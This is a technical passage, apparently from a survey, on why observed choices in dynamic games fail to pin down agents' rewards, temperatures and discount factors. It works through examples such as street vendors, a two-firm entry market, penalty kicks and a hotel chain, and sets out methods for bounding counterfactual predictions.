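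For a single agent, there is an exact condition under which a change of kernel causes no such problem. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, report it from earlier work. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_0 for the matrix under a reference action. If the reward itself stays the same, all fitting rewards imply the same new behavior only if

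(I − γP_a)(I − γP_0)⁻¹ = (I − γP*_a)(I − γP*_0)⁻¹

for every action a. The condition holds exactly when every shaping term for the old kernel is also a shaping term for the new one. To see why, note that φ produces the shaping term (I − γP_a)φ under action a. This term is harmless under the new kernel if it equals (I − γP*_a)φ* for some other function φ*. The reference action determines φ*, and the condition requires the same φ* to work for all the other actions. Few changes of kernel satisfy this.

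Lu and colleagues and Devlin and Kudenko define shaping in a way that avoids the problem. Their agents receive a bonus that depends on the next state, after that state is known, so the bonus adjusts automatically to a new kernel. An analyst can't make the same adjustment to a recovered reward without knowing φ.

### When opponents change

Every morning, two street vendors, A and B, each choose between the beach and the station. B goes to each half the time, and A goes to the beach 73.1% of the time. A's temperature is 1 and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 73.1%, so A's average reward must be 1 higher at the beach than at the station. Here are two rewards that fit.

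| | A doesn't care where B is | A likes to be near B |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the beach when B is at the beach | 1 | 4 |
| Advantage of the beach when B is at the station | 1 | −2 |
| How often A goes to the beach if B goes there 50% of the time | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| How often A goes to the beach if B goes there 10% of the time | 73.1% | 19.8% |

The last row shows what happens if someone pays B to work at the station. Suppose B also has a temperature of 1, was indifferent between the two places before the payment, and doesn't care where A goes. A payment of log 9, about 2.2, then makes B nine times as likely to choose the station as the beach. If A doesn't care where B is, A's behavior doesn't change. If A likes to be near B, the beach's average advantage for A becomes 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4, and A goes there only 19.8% of the time.

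In general, let δ be the averaging term that separates the analyst's reward from the true one. When the opponents' policy moves from π_-i to π*_-i, the analyst's averaged reward becomes wrong by

Σ_b ( π*_-i(b | s) − π_-i(b | s) ) δ(s, a, b).

A small change in the opponents' policy causes only a small error if δ is small, but a single equilibrium does not bound δ. For example, A's advantages could be 31 and −29, which also average 1. If B then went to the station on 51% of days instead of 50%, A would go to the beach on 59.9% of days instead of 73.1%.

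B's behavior was easy to predict here because B's reward didn't depend on what A did. If it did, a wrong prediction about A would lead to a wrong prediction about B, which would cause further error in the prediction about A. The table below shows when each ambiguity can cause an error.

| What changes | Shaping | Averaging ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reward, by a known amount, while opponents keep their policies | Harmless | Harmless |
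| The opponents' policies | Harmless | Can mislead |
| The kernel, while opponents keep their policies | Can mislead | Harmless |
| The kernel, and opponents respond | Can mislead | Can mislead |

### Rewards that depend only on what others do

Some averaging terms are less harmful to prediction than the one in the vendor example. Suppose agent i's reward includes a term h(s, b) that depends on the opponents' actions but not on its own. In a one-shot game, this term adds the same number to the value of each of agent i's actions, so it never affects the agent's choices, whatever the opponents do. It can still greatly affect welfare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting but would like the other to cooperate. If the benefit of the other's cooperation is subtracted from each player's reward, both players behave exactly as before, but neither cares any longer what the other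 does. One-shot play therefore can't show whether the players would be better off if both cooperated.

In a dynamic game, an agent may be able to influence what its opponents do later, and h gives it a reason to try. Let h̄(s) be the average of h(s, b) over the opponents' current policy. By the equivalence theorem, adding h leaves agent i's behavior unchanged exactly when h̄ is a shaping term in its single-agent problem, so that for some function φ and every action a,

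h̄(s) = φ(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄(s' | s, a) φ(s').

The left side doesn't depend on a, so the expected value of φ(s') must be the same for all of agent i's actions. Then φ(s) is the expected discounted sum of h from state s onward, and h leaves predicted behavior unchanged only if agent i can't influence that sum.

Suppose A's owner has another business that loses 5 each month B is in the market, whether or not A is. A has no entry costs, its temperature is 1, its discount factor is 0.9, and it breaks even in the market regardless of B, so without the other business it would be in half the time. If B is in 45% of the time regardless of what A did the month before, A can't affect the losses and is still in half the time. But if B is in 30% of the time after a month with A in the market and 60% of the time after a month without A, then being in this month reduces next month's expected loss by 1.5.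 That reduction is worth 1.35 now, so A is in the market 79.4% of the time.

An observer with records only from a period when B ignored A couldn't tell whether the owner has the other business. If B then became easier to deter, the observer wouldn't know whether to expect A in the market 50% or 79.4% of the time. A different kernel doesn't necessarily help. Liu and Lin point out that h stays hidden under every kernel if it has the same average in every state under each opponent policy that the observer has seen.

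### A duopoly with two explanations

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how badly predictions can go wrong when two agents respond to each other. Two identical firms decide each period whether to be in a market. In the true model, a firm earns 1.2 if it is alone in the market and loses 1.2 if both firms are in. It pays 0.2 to enter and receives 0.1 when it leaves. They then construct an alternative reward that is zero unless both firms are in the market. When both are in, the reward depends on which firms were in last period, ranging from −1.11 for a firm that has just joined its rival to 1.51 for a firm whose rival has just joined it. Both rewards produce the same equilibrium.

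Now entry becomes more expensive by 0.25. The table gives the probability that a firm is in the market this period.

| Last period | Before the change | After, if the rival keeps its old policy (either reward) | New equilibrium, true reward | New equilibrium, alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms out | 57.6% | 52.7% | 63.4% | 51.6% |
| Only the rival in | 30.5% | 25.7% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
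| Only this firm in | 84.2% | 87.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% |
| Both firms in | 59.5% | 64.3% | 69.2% | 61.2% |

If the rival keeps its old policy, the two rewards imply the same response. This is the single-agent case, in which a known addition to the reward has the same effect under every reward that fits. Once the rival responds as well, the two rewards predict opposite changes in entry. Under the true reward, firms enter an empty market more often than before, even though entry costs more, because a firm that enters alone now faces less risk that its rival will follow. Under the alternative reward, being alone in the market earns nothing, and firms enter less often.

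Kalouptsidi and colleagues use the result on kernels to explain the disagreement. When the rival changes its policy, the firm's averaged kernel changes, and predictions after a kernel change are usually not identified. They conjecture that nearly all practically relevant predictions in dynamic games are also not identified.

By the shaping theorem, if the two rewards differed only by shaping, they would have the same equilibria after the change, because the game's kernel stays the same and both rewards change by the same known amount. But the new equilibrium under the true reward isn't an equilibrium under the alternative one, so the rewards must also differ by an averaging term, which explains the different predictions. The private shocks in this game have a normal distribution, but the cancellation in the proof works for any noise. So the conjecture depends on how much the analyst knows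 about the firms' effects on each other. An analyst who knew enough about how each firm's profit depends on its rival's actions to rule out the averaging ambiguity could find every new equilibrium after a known tax or subsidy without resolving the shaping ambiguity.

### Bounds instead of a single prediction

An analyst who can't determine the reward can still find the lowest and highest predictions among all rewards that fit the observed choices. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach for single agents. The method rules out rewards that violate mild assumptions, such as that costs can't be negative. It then searches the remaining rewards for the smallest and largest value of whatever the analyst wants to know, such as a firm's average profit after a policy change.

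In one of their examples, a government pays 20% of a firm's entry cost. The analyst doesn't know the entry cost, so the subsidy isn't a known addition to the reward, and its effect isn't identified even for a single firm. The true effect is to reduce the share of time the firm spends in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because the firm leaves more readily when returning costs less. Suppose the analyst knows the firm's profits before fixed costs, and assumes that staying out pays nothing and that fixed and entry costs aren't negative. The effect then lies between a decrease of 12.4 points and no change. If the analyst also assumes that the firm earns more when demand is high, and that entry costs more than one period's profit but less than the expected profit from staying in forever, the decrease is between 3.4 and 12.4 points. Under these assumptions, the analyst can conclude that the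 subsidy reduces the firm's time in the market.

The same economists also reexamined a study of Colombian knitting mills by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which found that subsidies for export revenue bring in the most exports per peso spent, followed by subsidies for the fixed costs of exporting and then subsidies for the cost of starting to export (entry subsidies). Under assumptions like those in the entry example, revenue subsidies bring in about 15.1 pesos of exports per peso, fixed-cost subsidies between 11.7 and 13.3, and entry subsidies between 7.9 and 12.9. The last two ranges overlap, so their order is uncertain. If the analyst also assumes that what a firm receives when it stops exporting doesn't vary with market conditions, those ranges narrow to 11.9 to 12.6 and 8.9 to 9.4, which supports the original ranking. But the sample has only 64 firms, and the 90% confidence intervals for these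 two subsidies still overlap.

In simple games, the analyst can also bound the predicted behavior. In the vendor example, let x be the beach's advantage for A when B is at the beach, and y its advantage when B is at the station. The original behavior implies that x + y = 2. After the payment to B, the beach's average advantage for A is 0.1x + 0.9y, or 1.8 − 0.8x. If the analyst knows only that x and y are both between −4 and 4, A will go to the beach between 19.8% and 96.8% of the time. If the analyst knows instead that A prefers the beach wherever B is, the range narrows to between 55.0% and 85.8%.

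The calculation is easy because B ignores A. When both agents respond to each other, the analyst has to consider every combination of rewards that fits the observed behavior, and a combination may have several equilibria after the change. The 2026 method doesn't cover this case.

### Learning enough to act well

A recovered reward can be far from the true one and still lead to a nearly optimal decision. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* applies this idea to a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds with logit noise. The leader knows its own reward but not the follower's. A policy's loss is how much less the leader earns with it than with the best possible policy, given how the follower really responds. The paper's goal, which it calls strategic identifiability, is to recover a follower reward for which a leader who optimizes against it as if it were true has only a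 small loss.

Even this weaker goal can be impossible to achieve if the leader has only played one policy. Suppose that a leader chooses between actions 1 and 2 with equal probability, and that a follower with temperature 1 chooses "accept" and "refuse" equally often. The leader earns 1 whenever the follower accepts. The follower might prefer accepting by 0.5 when the leader plays action 1 and refusing by 0.5 when the leader plays action 2, or the other way around. The follower's preferences average to zero in both cases, so we can't distinguish them with any amount of data from this policy.

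If the leader guesses which action the follower likes and always plays it, the follower accepts 62.2% of the time when the guess is right and 37.8% when it is wrong. If the leader continues to mix equally, the follower accepts 50% of the time, which is 12.2 points below the best possible result in either case. Any other policy has a larger loss in one of the two cases. The paper proves that a pair of rewards like this exists for every policy the leader might have been playing. However many observations it has, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with a probability above one half. That amount depends only on the follower's temperature and shrinks as the temperature rises, because a very noisy follower hardly responds to the leader.

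The solution is for the leader to vary its policy on purpose. In the example, playing action 1 more often for a while would reveal which case is true. For larger games, the paper assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and gives an algorithm for learning the weights:

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader plays a fixed schedule of policies, chosen in advance so that the responses carry some information about every combination of weights that can affect the follower's behavior.
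2. The leader estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the observed responses most probable.
3. It works out which policy would produce the most informative response, given what is still uncertain, then plays that policy and observes one action by the follower.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for K rounds and then chooses the policy that is best against the final estimate.

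The algorithm measures information by how much a change in the weights would alter the probabilities of the follower's actions. This suits the leader's goal, because an error in the weights that hardly alters these probabilities also hardly reduces the leader's reward.

The paper proves that, with high probability, the leader's loss after K rounds is at most proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the temperature and the size of the rewards. The leader therefore needs about four times as many rounds to halve the loss. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on K in general, because in some games every algorithm has an expected loss of at least a constant times √(d/K). This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √d. The guarantee also requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially as the follower's temperature falls,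 because a follower with little noise rarely takes an inferior action.

A simulation based on Lobéké National Park in Cameroon tests the algorithm. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers choose among 23 locations whose value comes from data on elephant movements. The rangers must learn three weights for how much the poachers care about the value of a location, the patrols there, and the combination of the two. On the rangers' original objective, the algorithm did about as well as or better than all the alternatives. Its closest competitor learned from poachers' responses to a single patrol policy that is optimal against the true reward, which rangers wouldn't know in practice. The algorithm had a clearer advantage when the rangers reused the learned reward for new objectives, such as protecting particular areas.

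This simulation is a fairly easy test of the problem that motivates the paper. The simulated poachers follow the logit model exactly, and their reward really is a combination of the three features. One patrol policy gives 22 independent ratios between the probabilities of the 23 locations, normally more than enough to determine three weights. That probably explains why learning from a single policy worked almost as well on the original objective. Choosing informative patrols mostly reduces sampling error here, whereas in the two-action example it is the only way to learn the follower's preferences.

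The paper's guarantees apply only to one-shot games that the leader and follower play repeatedly. In a Markov game, the leader would also have to steer play into the states where the follower's choices are informative, and the paper does not resolve how to do this.

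## Scale, constants, reference actions and discounting

The equivalence theorem assumes that the analyst knows each agent's temperature and discount factor, but records of play contain neither. It also leaves the potential free, so an analyst who wants a single reward function has to choose a potential. Economists and computer scientists usually fill these gaps by convention, fixing a scale, a zero point, the reward of one action and a discount factor for each agent. Whether each convention is harmless or misleading depends on how the recovered reward is used.

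### Scale

If an agent's rewards and temperature both grow by a factor k, its values grow by the same factor. Its log-odds are value differences divided by temperature, so its choices stay the same. A careful agent playing for small stakes can therefore make the same choices as a careless one playing for large stakes. Economists usually set λ = 1, which expresses every reward in units of the temperature.

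The choice of unit matters when the analyst combines the recovered reward with an amount from outside the model. The firm that advertised 58.7% of the time had a temperature of 1, a cost of 1 per advertisement and a reward of 5 from high demand. A firm with a temperature of 2, a cost of 2 and a reward of 10 would behave identically. But a tax of 1 on each advertisement lowers the first firm's log-odds by 1 and the second's by 0.5, so the first advertises 34.3% of the time and the second 46.3%. An analyst who sees how a firm responds to a tax of known size can therefore work out its temperature.

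Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study the scale problem in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights θ, and that both players have the same unknown temperature λ. Each player's log-odds then give linear equations in the weights, which together have the form

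Xθ = λy.

The matrix X contains the features averaged over the opponent's play, and y contains the observed log-odds. Doubling both θ and λ leaves the equation true, so Virk and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the length of θ, and they set it to 1. They prove that play then determines θ and λ if and only if X has rank d and play isn't uniform (y ≠ 0). The second condition follows from the first, because a matrix of rank d can't map a nonzero θ to zero. Matching pennies violates both conditions. Both players choose heads half the time at every temperature and for any stakes, so the analyst can't infer either from their play.

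To estimate the weights, Virk and colleagues compute θ/λ by least squares, then rescale it to the assumed length. If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated weights and temperature are both wrong by that factor. This doesn't affect the direction of θ, which gives the relative importance of the features. In simulations they varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true one, and the error in the direction stayed small.

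They also compared their method with one that assumes a temperature instead of a length. The true temperature was 2, and the true θ had length 1. With 10,000 observations, the average error in θ was 0.12 for their method, 0.14 for an analyst who knew the temperature, 0.50 for one who assumed a temperature of 1, and 1.04 for one who assumed 4. The last two errors are almost exactly what halving or doubling a vector of length 1 would produce. Their method did well because it used the true length, which, like the true temperature, is outside information.

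The length of the weights is even harder to know in a Markov game. Virk and colleagues assume there that Q, rather than the reward, is a weighted sum of features, so the weights whose length they fix reflect discounted future rewards as well as present ones. Their rank condition also rules out potential shaping, which adds φ(s) to Q, because under that condition no combination of the features depends on the state alone.

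### Two temperatures in a zero-sum game

If the players have different temperatures, an analyst can use the zero-sum assumption to find the ratio of the temperatures. Suppose a kicker and a goalkeeper each choose left or right for a penalty kick, and the analyst knows the chance of a goal for each pair of choices.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 90% |
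| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 70% |

A goal is worth g to the kicker and −g to the goalkeeper. The kicker shoots left 40% of the time, and the goalkeeper dives left 55% of the time. Against this goalkeeper, shooting left lowers the chance of a goal by 0.13, and the kicker's log-odds of shooting left are −0.405, so g is 3.12 times the kicker's temperature. Against this kicker, diving left lowers the chance of a goal by 0.04, and the goalkeeper's log-odds of diving left are 0.201, so g is 5.02 times the goalkeeper's temperature. The kicker's temperature is therefore 1.6 times the goalkeeper's. Observing more penalties cannot determine g, because a g of 10 with temperatures of 3.2 and 2.0 gives the same choice probabilities as a g of 100 with temperatures of 32 and 20.

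The same reasoning applies to a Markov game with M states in which the two players have A and B actions and the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Eliminating the values leaves M(A − 1) + M(B − 1) equations that are linear in the d weights and the two temperatures. The equations have no constant term, so multiplying any solution by a positive number gives another solution. If d + 1 of them are independent, the solution is unique up to this scaling, and the analyst can recover the ratio of the temperatures but not the common scale.

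With too few equations, even the ratio remains unknown. In the stag hunt, the analyst recovered the true rewards by assuming that both hunters had the same rewards and knowing that their temperatures were 2 and 1. If the temperatures are unknown, the same play also fits two hunters with temperatures of about 0.78 and 0.47 who each get 1 more reward from stag, whatever the other does.

### Constants and comparisons between agents

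An analyst can never determine the constant in an agent's reward from behavior. Even after resolving every other ambiguity, the analyst can still choose any constant and scale for each agent.

As a result, behavior alone doesn't show which of two agents cares more about something. Suppose a city has one permit to sell at the beach, and whichever of its two vendors doesn't get it must work at the station. From past choices, the log-odds of choosing the beach are 2 for vendor A and 1 for vendor B. If both have a temperature of 1, A gains more from the permit (2 versus 1). If B's temperature is 3 instead, B gains more (3 versus 2).

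Setting every temperature to 1 and adding up the recovered rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives less weight to agents that choose more noisily. If a company runs two copies of a pricing program with the same reward but sets one copy's temperature twice as high, that copy's recovered reward will put half as much weight on profit.

To find the option with the largest total gain for a fixed group of agents, the analyst needs their relative scales but not their constants. Finding out which agent is worst off requires both. The analyst needs neither to tell whether every agent prefers one option to another. Ranking options by the product of the agents' gains over a fixed fallback also requires neither, because changing the scales multiplies every product by the same number.

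The zero-sum assumption itself compares the agents' rewards, because it sets the kicker's gain from a goal equal to the goalkeeper's loss. If the gain were twice the loss, the same penalties would imply that the kicker's temperature is 3.2 times the goalkeeper's, not 1.6 times.

Money can provide a common unit. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) considers firms whose variable profits (revenue minus costs that depend on output) an analyst can estimate from prices and quantities. If those profits vary while other conditions stay the same, the analyst can infer from the firms' responses how many dollars correspond to one unit of log-odds. The analyst can then add up profits across firms, though a dollar may still matter more to one owner than to another.

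### What a zero-reward action does

Economists often pick a potential by setting the reward of one reference action, action 0, to zero in every state. In a single-agent problem, the formula for fitting rewards then becomes, for that action,

V(s) = γ E[V(s') | s, 0] − λ log π(0 | s).

As Kang points out, this looks like a Bellman equation with −λ log π(0 | s) in place of the reward. It has exactly one solution, so the convention selects exactly one potential, and the rewards of all the other actions follow. If the true rewards are r_0 for the reference action and r_a for action a, listed over states, the analyst recovers

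r_a − (I − γP_a)(I − γP_0)⁻¹ r_0.

Kang calls setting r_0 to zero a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behavior the model can fit. But unless the true r_0 is zero, the recovered reward generally depends on the original transition probabilities, so predictions can fail when these change.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show that when a firm enters and exits a market, three amounts can't be separately identified from its behavior. These are the fixed cost it pays while it operates, the entry cost it pays when it starts, and the scrap value it receives when it leaves. Most of the studies they review set the scrap value to zero, and several others set the fixed cost to zero. In one of their examples, a hotel chain may buy land, a building and furniture when it enters a town and sell them when it leaves.

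Let z be the price of land and k(z) the amount for which the chain can sell its hotel. If the analyst sets the scrap value to zero, the formula above gives

recovered profit = true profit − k(z) + γ E[k(z') | z]

recovered entry cost = true entry cost − k(z).

The recovered entry cost is the sunk cost. The recovered profit includes the discounted gain or loss the chain expects from selling the hotel next year instead of now, so it depends on how land prices used to move.

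Suppose the hotel earns 0.5 a year after fixed costs and sells for 2 when land is cheap and 6 when it is expensive. Opening a hotel costs 1 more than its current sale price. The chain's temperature is 1, its discount factor is 0.9, and land is equally likely to be cheap or expensive next year, whatever its price this year. The recovered profit is then 2.1 when land is cheap and −1.9 when it is expensive. A new law freezes the price of land at its current level. The table gives the probability that an open hotel stays open for another year.

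| Price of land | Before the freeze | After, true rewards | After, predicted with zero scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 92.8% | 69.4% | 94.9% |
| Expensive | 19.1% | 57.6% | 14.0% |

Before the freeze, the chain held on to hotels on cheap land partly because the land might become expensive, and it sold when prices were high. The freeze removes both motives. The analyst mistook expected gains and losses on land for operating profit, and so predicts changes in the wrong direction. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki also found in numerical examples that normalization can reverse the sign of a predicted effect.

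An earlier section explained that some predictions are still correct under the convention, including the effect of a known subsidy on a single firm. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) extends the analysis to many other changes, including changes in the set of actions an agent can take. Where companies often buy each other, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest using data on sale prices to separate the three amounts.

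### Reference actions in games

In a game, economists usually set R_i(s, 0, b) to zero for every opponents' action b. This again determines V, and therefore the averaged reward of each of the agent's other actions. But the analyst still doesn't know how those rewards vary with b. In the notation used earlier, M(A − 1)(B − 1) free numbers remain, all of them averaging terms. The convention reduces the free numbers from 12 to 4 in the two-firm entry market and from 992 to 480 in the five-firm market. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that identifying the remaining numbers requires exclusion restrictions.

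Setting these rewards to zero also assumes that an agent playing its reference action doesn't care what the others do. This may be reasonable for a firm that is out of the market, but not if its owner has another business that loses money whenever the rival is in the market. Rewards estimated under this convention would still fit the firm's behavior, but they would attribute its efforts to keep the rival out to the profits it makes from being in the market.

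In a one-shot game, the convention does not affect predicted choices. The agent cannot influence its opponents' actions, so a reward that depends only on those actions does not change what the agent chooses.

### Why choices don't reveal the discount factor

For any discount factor γ in [0, 1) and any function V, the formula in the single-agent theorem gives a reward that fits the policy π. With V = 0, this reward is λ log π(a | s) for every γ. Setting the reference action's reward to zero leaves one fitting reward for each γ.

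The firm from the earlier example is alone in its market and has a temperature of 1. It stays in 90% of the time as an incumbent and enters 20% of the time as an outsider. The analyst assumes that leaving and staying out both have a reward of zero. The table shows what the analyst would infer under three discount factors, and what each implies about a permanent tax of 1 per month in the market.

| Discount factor | Monthly profit | Entry cost | Incumbent stays after the tax |
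|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.58 | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 3.58 | 66.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 3.58 | 46.8% |

A patient firm stays partly to avoid paying the entry cost again, so a small profit is enough to explain why it stays. An impatient firm ignores the future, so it must be earning more now. The tax has a larger effect on the patient firm, which also takes next year's taxes into account. If the firm's accounts showed that it earns 1.16 a month, the discount factor would have to be 0.5.

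According to Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, most applied studies assume a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Studies that estimate it often find lower values.

### Restrictions that reveal it

One way to learn γ is to find a variable that affects an agent's future rewards but not its present ones. An agent that ignores this variable is probably myopic. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a study by Chevalier and Goolsbee in which the variable was a textbook's resale price, and the students were strongly forward-looking. In the simplest version, if raising next year's resale price by $10 attracts as many buyers as cutting today's price by $8, then γ is 0.8.

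In longer problems, the future values themselves depend on γ, so the restriction becomes a polynomial equation that may have several solutions. Hao and colleagues show that the equation has fewer solutions in [0, 1) than there are states, unless it holds for every γ. If the restriction only makes certain rewards equal or proportional, the temperature cancels out, so the analyst can find γ without knowing the scale.

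Komarova and colleagues (2018) instead assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that choices then determine both the weights and γ, except in special cases. Sometimes a few weights remain undetermined even if γ is known, but the values the analyst assigns them don't affect the inferred value of γ. This approach works only if there are few features, because with a separate feature for every state and action, a weighted sum can equal any reward, and γ is again undetermined. Hao and colleagues object that economic theory rarely implies such a formula. They prefer to restrict the shape of the reward, for example by requiring it to increase with some variable.

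They apply this idea to farmers in Story County, Iowa, who choose each year between corn and soybeans. Soybeans improve the soil, so planting corn two years in a row lowers the farmer's later payoffs. They assume that the immediate payoff from planting corn after corn never falls as market conditions become more favorable to corn. Under this assumption, γ is between 0.681 and 0.848 for a group of fields where farmers plant corn after corn about 40% of the time.

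Both bounds on γ come from small changes in behavior. When conditions improve from poor to medium, the rate of corn after corn rises from 38.5% to 43.1%, while its future cost shrinks. If γ were too high, the smaller future cost would more than explain the rise, so the immediate payoff would have to fall, which the assumption rules out. When conditions improve from medium to good, the rate drops to 41.6%, while the future cost grows. If γ were too low, the larger future cost wouldn't be enough to explain the drop, so the immediate payoff would again have to fall.

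The estimate is fragile. Two other ways of grouping the fields give ranges of 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771. The authors also estimated the transition probabilities from only 16 year-to-year changes in market conditions. When they didn't smooth these probabilities, the range became 0.459 to 0.629, which doesn't overlap with the original range.

### Discount factors in games

Hao and colleagues also give the first formal analysis of this problem for dynamic games. Their basic method assumes that the analyst knows what a firm earns when it is out of the market, and that the firm's profit in the market doesn't depend on what its rivals did last period. Under a rank condition, these assumptions give exactly one reward for each value of γ. Any further restriction on the reward can then be used to test γ, and usually only a few values satisfy it.

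One such restriction is that a firm's profit depends on how many rivals are in the market but not on which ones. With only two firms, this rules nothing out, because each firm has just one rival. Another restriction, which can work with two firms, is that a larger market adds the same amount to a firm's profit whatever its rivals do. The analyst can test each firm separately, so the firms may have different discount factors.

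The averaging ambiguity doesn't prevent any of this, because a firm's choices depend on its reward only through the averaged reward. Hao and colleagues therefore convert all the restrictions on the reward into restrictions on the averaged reward. This loses some information about how profit varies with the rivals' actions, but none about γ.

A simulation of three firms with discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 illustrates the method. The analyst doesn't know the firms' scrap values, but assumes that they don't depend on the rivals and that the entry cost doesn't vary with market size. Adding either of the two restrictions singles out the correct discount factor for each firm. The rewards remain undetermined until the analyst also assumes that the scrap value is proportional to market size. The calculation uses exact choice probabilities, so it doesn't show how well the method would work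 with limited data.

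## Reward restrictions that narrow the set

Assuming that rewards take a particular form can shrink the set of rewards that fit an equilibrium, which more data from the same equilibrium can't do. An analyst might assume that one player's gain is the other's loss, or that a rival's costs don't affect a firm's own profit. A false assumption also shrinks the set, but may leave only wrong rewards in it. So it matters whether observed play could contradict the assumption, which is possible only if some patterns of play fit no reward of the assumed form.

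### Zero-sum rewards

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices give information about the same reward. Let R(a, b) be what player 1 gains and player 2 loses in a one-shot game where they have m and n actions, so R has mn unknown values. Player 1's log-odds give m − 1 equations and player 2's give n − 1, all independent, which leaves (m − 1)(n − 1) + 1 degrees of freedom. One is the constant, and the rest are averaging terms, which must now average to zero over each player's policy.

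Because the equations are independent, they have a solution for any play that gives every action a positive probability. Play in a single equilibrium therefore can't contradict the zero-sum assumption by itself.

In the penalty-kick example from the previous section, the kicker shoots left 40% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 55% of the time. Suppose a goal is worth 1 to the kicker and −1 to the goalkeeper, and their temperatures are about 0.32 and 0.20. An analyst who knows all this still can't determine the chances of a goal, because both columns of the table are consistent with this information.

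| Kicker shoots | Goalkeeper dives | True chance of a goal | Another set of chances that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 50% | 77% |
| Left | Right | 90% | 57% |
| Right | Left | 90% | 72% |
| Right | Right | 70% | 92% |

In the last column, the goalkeeper does worse by guessing correctly.

### Rewards built from known features

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* adds the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, R(a, b) = f(a, b)·θ. Write μ and ν for the two players' policies. Putting the weighted sum into the log-odds equations gives

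Σ_b ν(b) [f(a, b) − f(1, b)]·θ = λ log( μ(a)/μ(1) )  for a = 2, …, m

Σ_a μ(a) [f(a, b) − f(a, 1)]·θ = −λ log( ν(b)/ν(1) )  for b = 2, …, n.

The minus sign is there because player 2 wants R to be small. These are m + n − 2 linear equations, Xθ = y, in d unknown weights. Virk and colleagues use the same system with an unknown temperature. Here both players have the same known temperature, but the equations also work with two different known temperatures. Play again determines θ exactly when X has rank d. This requires d ≤ m + n − 2, and every combination of features must affect how at least one player compares its actions. A feature that is the same for every pair of actions violates this condition.

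Suppose the analyst knows that a correct guess by the goalkeeper changes the chance of a goal by θ_1 on the left and θ_2 on the right, and that nothing else matters. The equations are

0.55θ_1 − 0.45θ_2 = −0.13

0.40θ_1 − 0.60θ_2 = −0.04.

The only solution is the correct one, θ_1 = −0.4 and θ_2 = −0.2. The averaging ambiguity is gone, and only the constant is still unknown.

The rank condition guarantees a single answer, but that answer is right only if the features are right. Suppose the analyst picks the wrong features, assuming that a correct guess has the same effect on both sides and that the kicker may be better on one side. These features also satisfy the rank condition and fit the data perfectly, but they would lead the analyst to conclude that a correct guess raises the chance of a goal by 20 percentage points.

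With two equations and two weights, observed play can't test whether the features are right. If both players could also choose the middle, there would be four equations, and most patterns of play would fit no pair of weights. In general, when X has rank d, play must satisfy m + n − 2 − d extra conditions. If it doesn't, the features could be wrong, but so could the temperatures, the logit form or the zero-sum assumption.

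If X has a lower rank, infinitely many weight vectors θ fit. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* keeps the set bounded by assuming a limit on the length of θ, and its algorithm estimates the whole set. If the analyst lets the effect of a correct guess differ between the sides and lets the kicker be better on one side, there are three weights and two equations, so the solutions lie on a line. If the length of θ is at most 1, the effect of a correct guess on the left can be anywhere between −86 and +76 percentage points. The limit determines both ends of this range.

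The paper suggests that an analyst who needs a single answer could take the shortest θ. In this example, the shortest θ gives a correct guess an effect of about −5 points on the left and +4 on the right, whereas the true effects are −40 and −20. Which θ is shortest also depends on the features' units, because changing a feature's units changes the size of its weight.

### Features in a Markov game

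The paper's Markov version has a finite number of steps, and rewards and transitions may differ from step to step. It assumes that the reward, the transition probabilities and Q are all linear in the same d features. At each step, every state contributes m + n − 2 equations for the weights of Q, so M states give M(m + n − 2) equations for d weights. Because the states share these weights, their combined equations can determine the weights of more features than one state's equations could. Once the analyst knows Q at two consecutive steps, the reward at the earlier step is that step's Q minus the discounted expected value of the next state.

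The paper's necessary and sufficient condition for a unique reward at a step, that the equations have rank d at that step and all later ones, can't hold under its own assumptions. Transition probabilities sum to one, so if they are linear in the features, some combination of the features equals 1 for every state and pair of actions. Adding that combination to Q doesn't change anyone's choices, so the rank is at most d − 1. With rank d − 1 at every step, play determines the reward at each step up to a constant, which can't be identified from behavior.

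Even this weaker result requires a strong assumption about values. Like the rank condition of Virk and colleagues, it excludes potential shaping by ruling out features that depend on the state alone. This also excludes simple rewards, such as one that gives player 1 an extra 5 in a particular state whatever the players do. Observed play can't be used to test this exclusion, because adding a feature that depends only on the state would leave every equation for Q unchanged. If there are more than d − 1 equations, observed play can be used to test the other features.

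The paper's objective also differs slightly from one in which each player gets a bonus only for its own entropy. It counts each player's bonus as a loss for the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. The difference does not matter in a one-shot game, because neither player can affect how random the other is. In a Markov game, a player can gain by steering toward states where its opponent is more predictable, so the same play can imply different rewards under the two objectives.

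### Separable rewards

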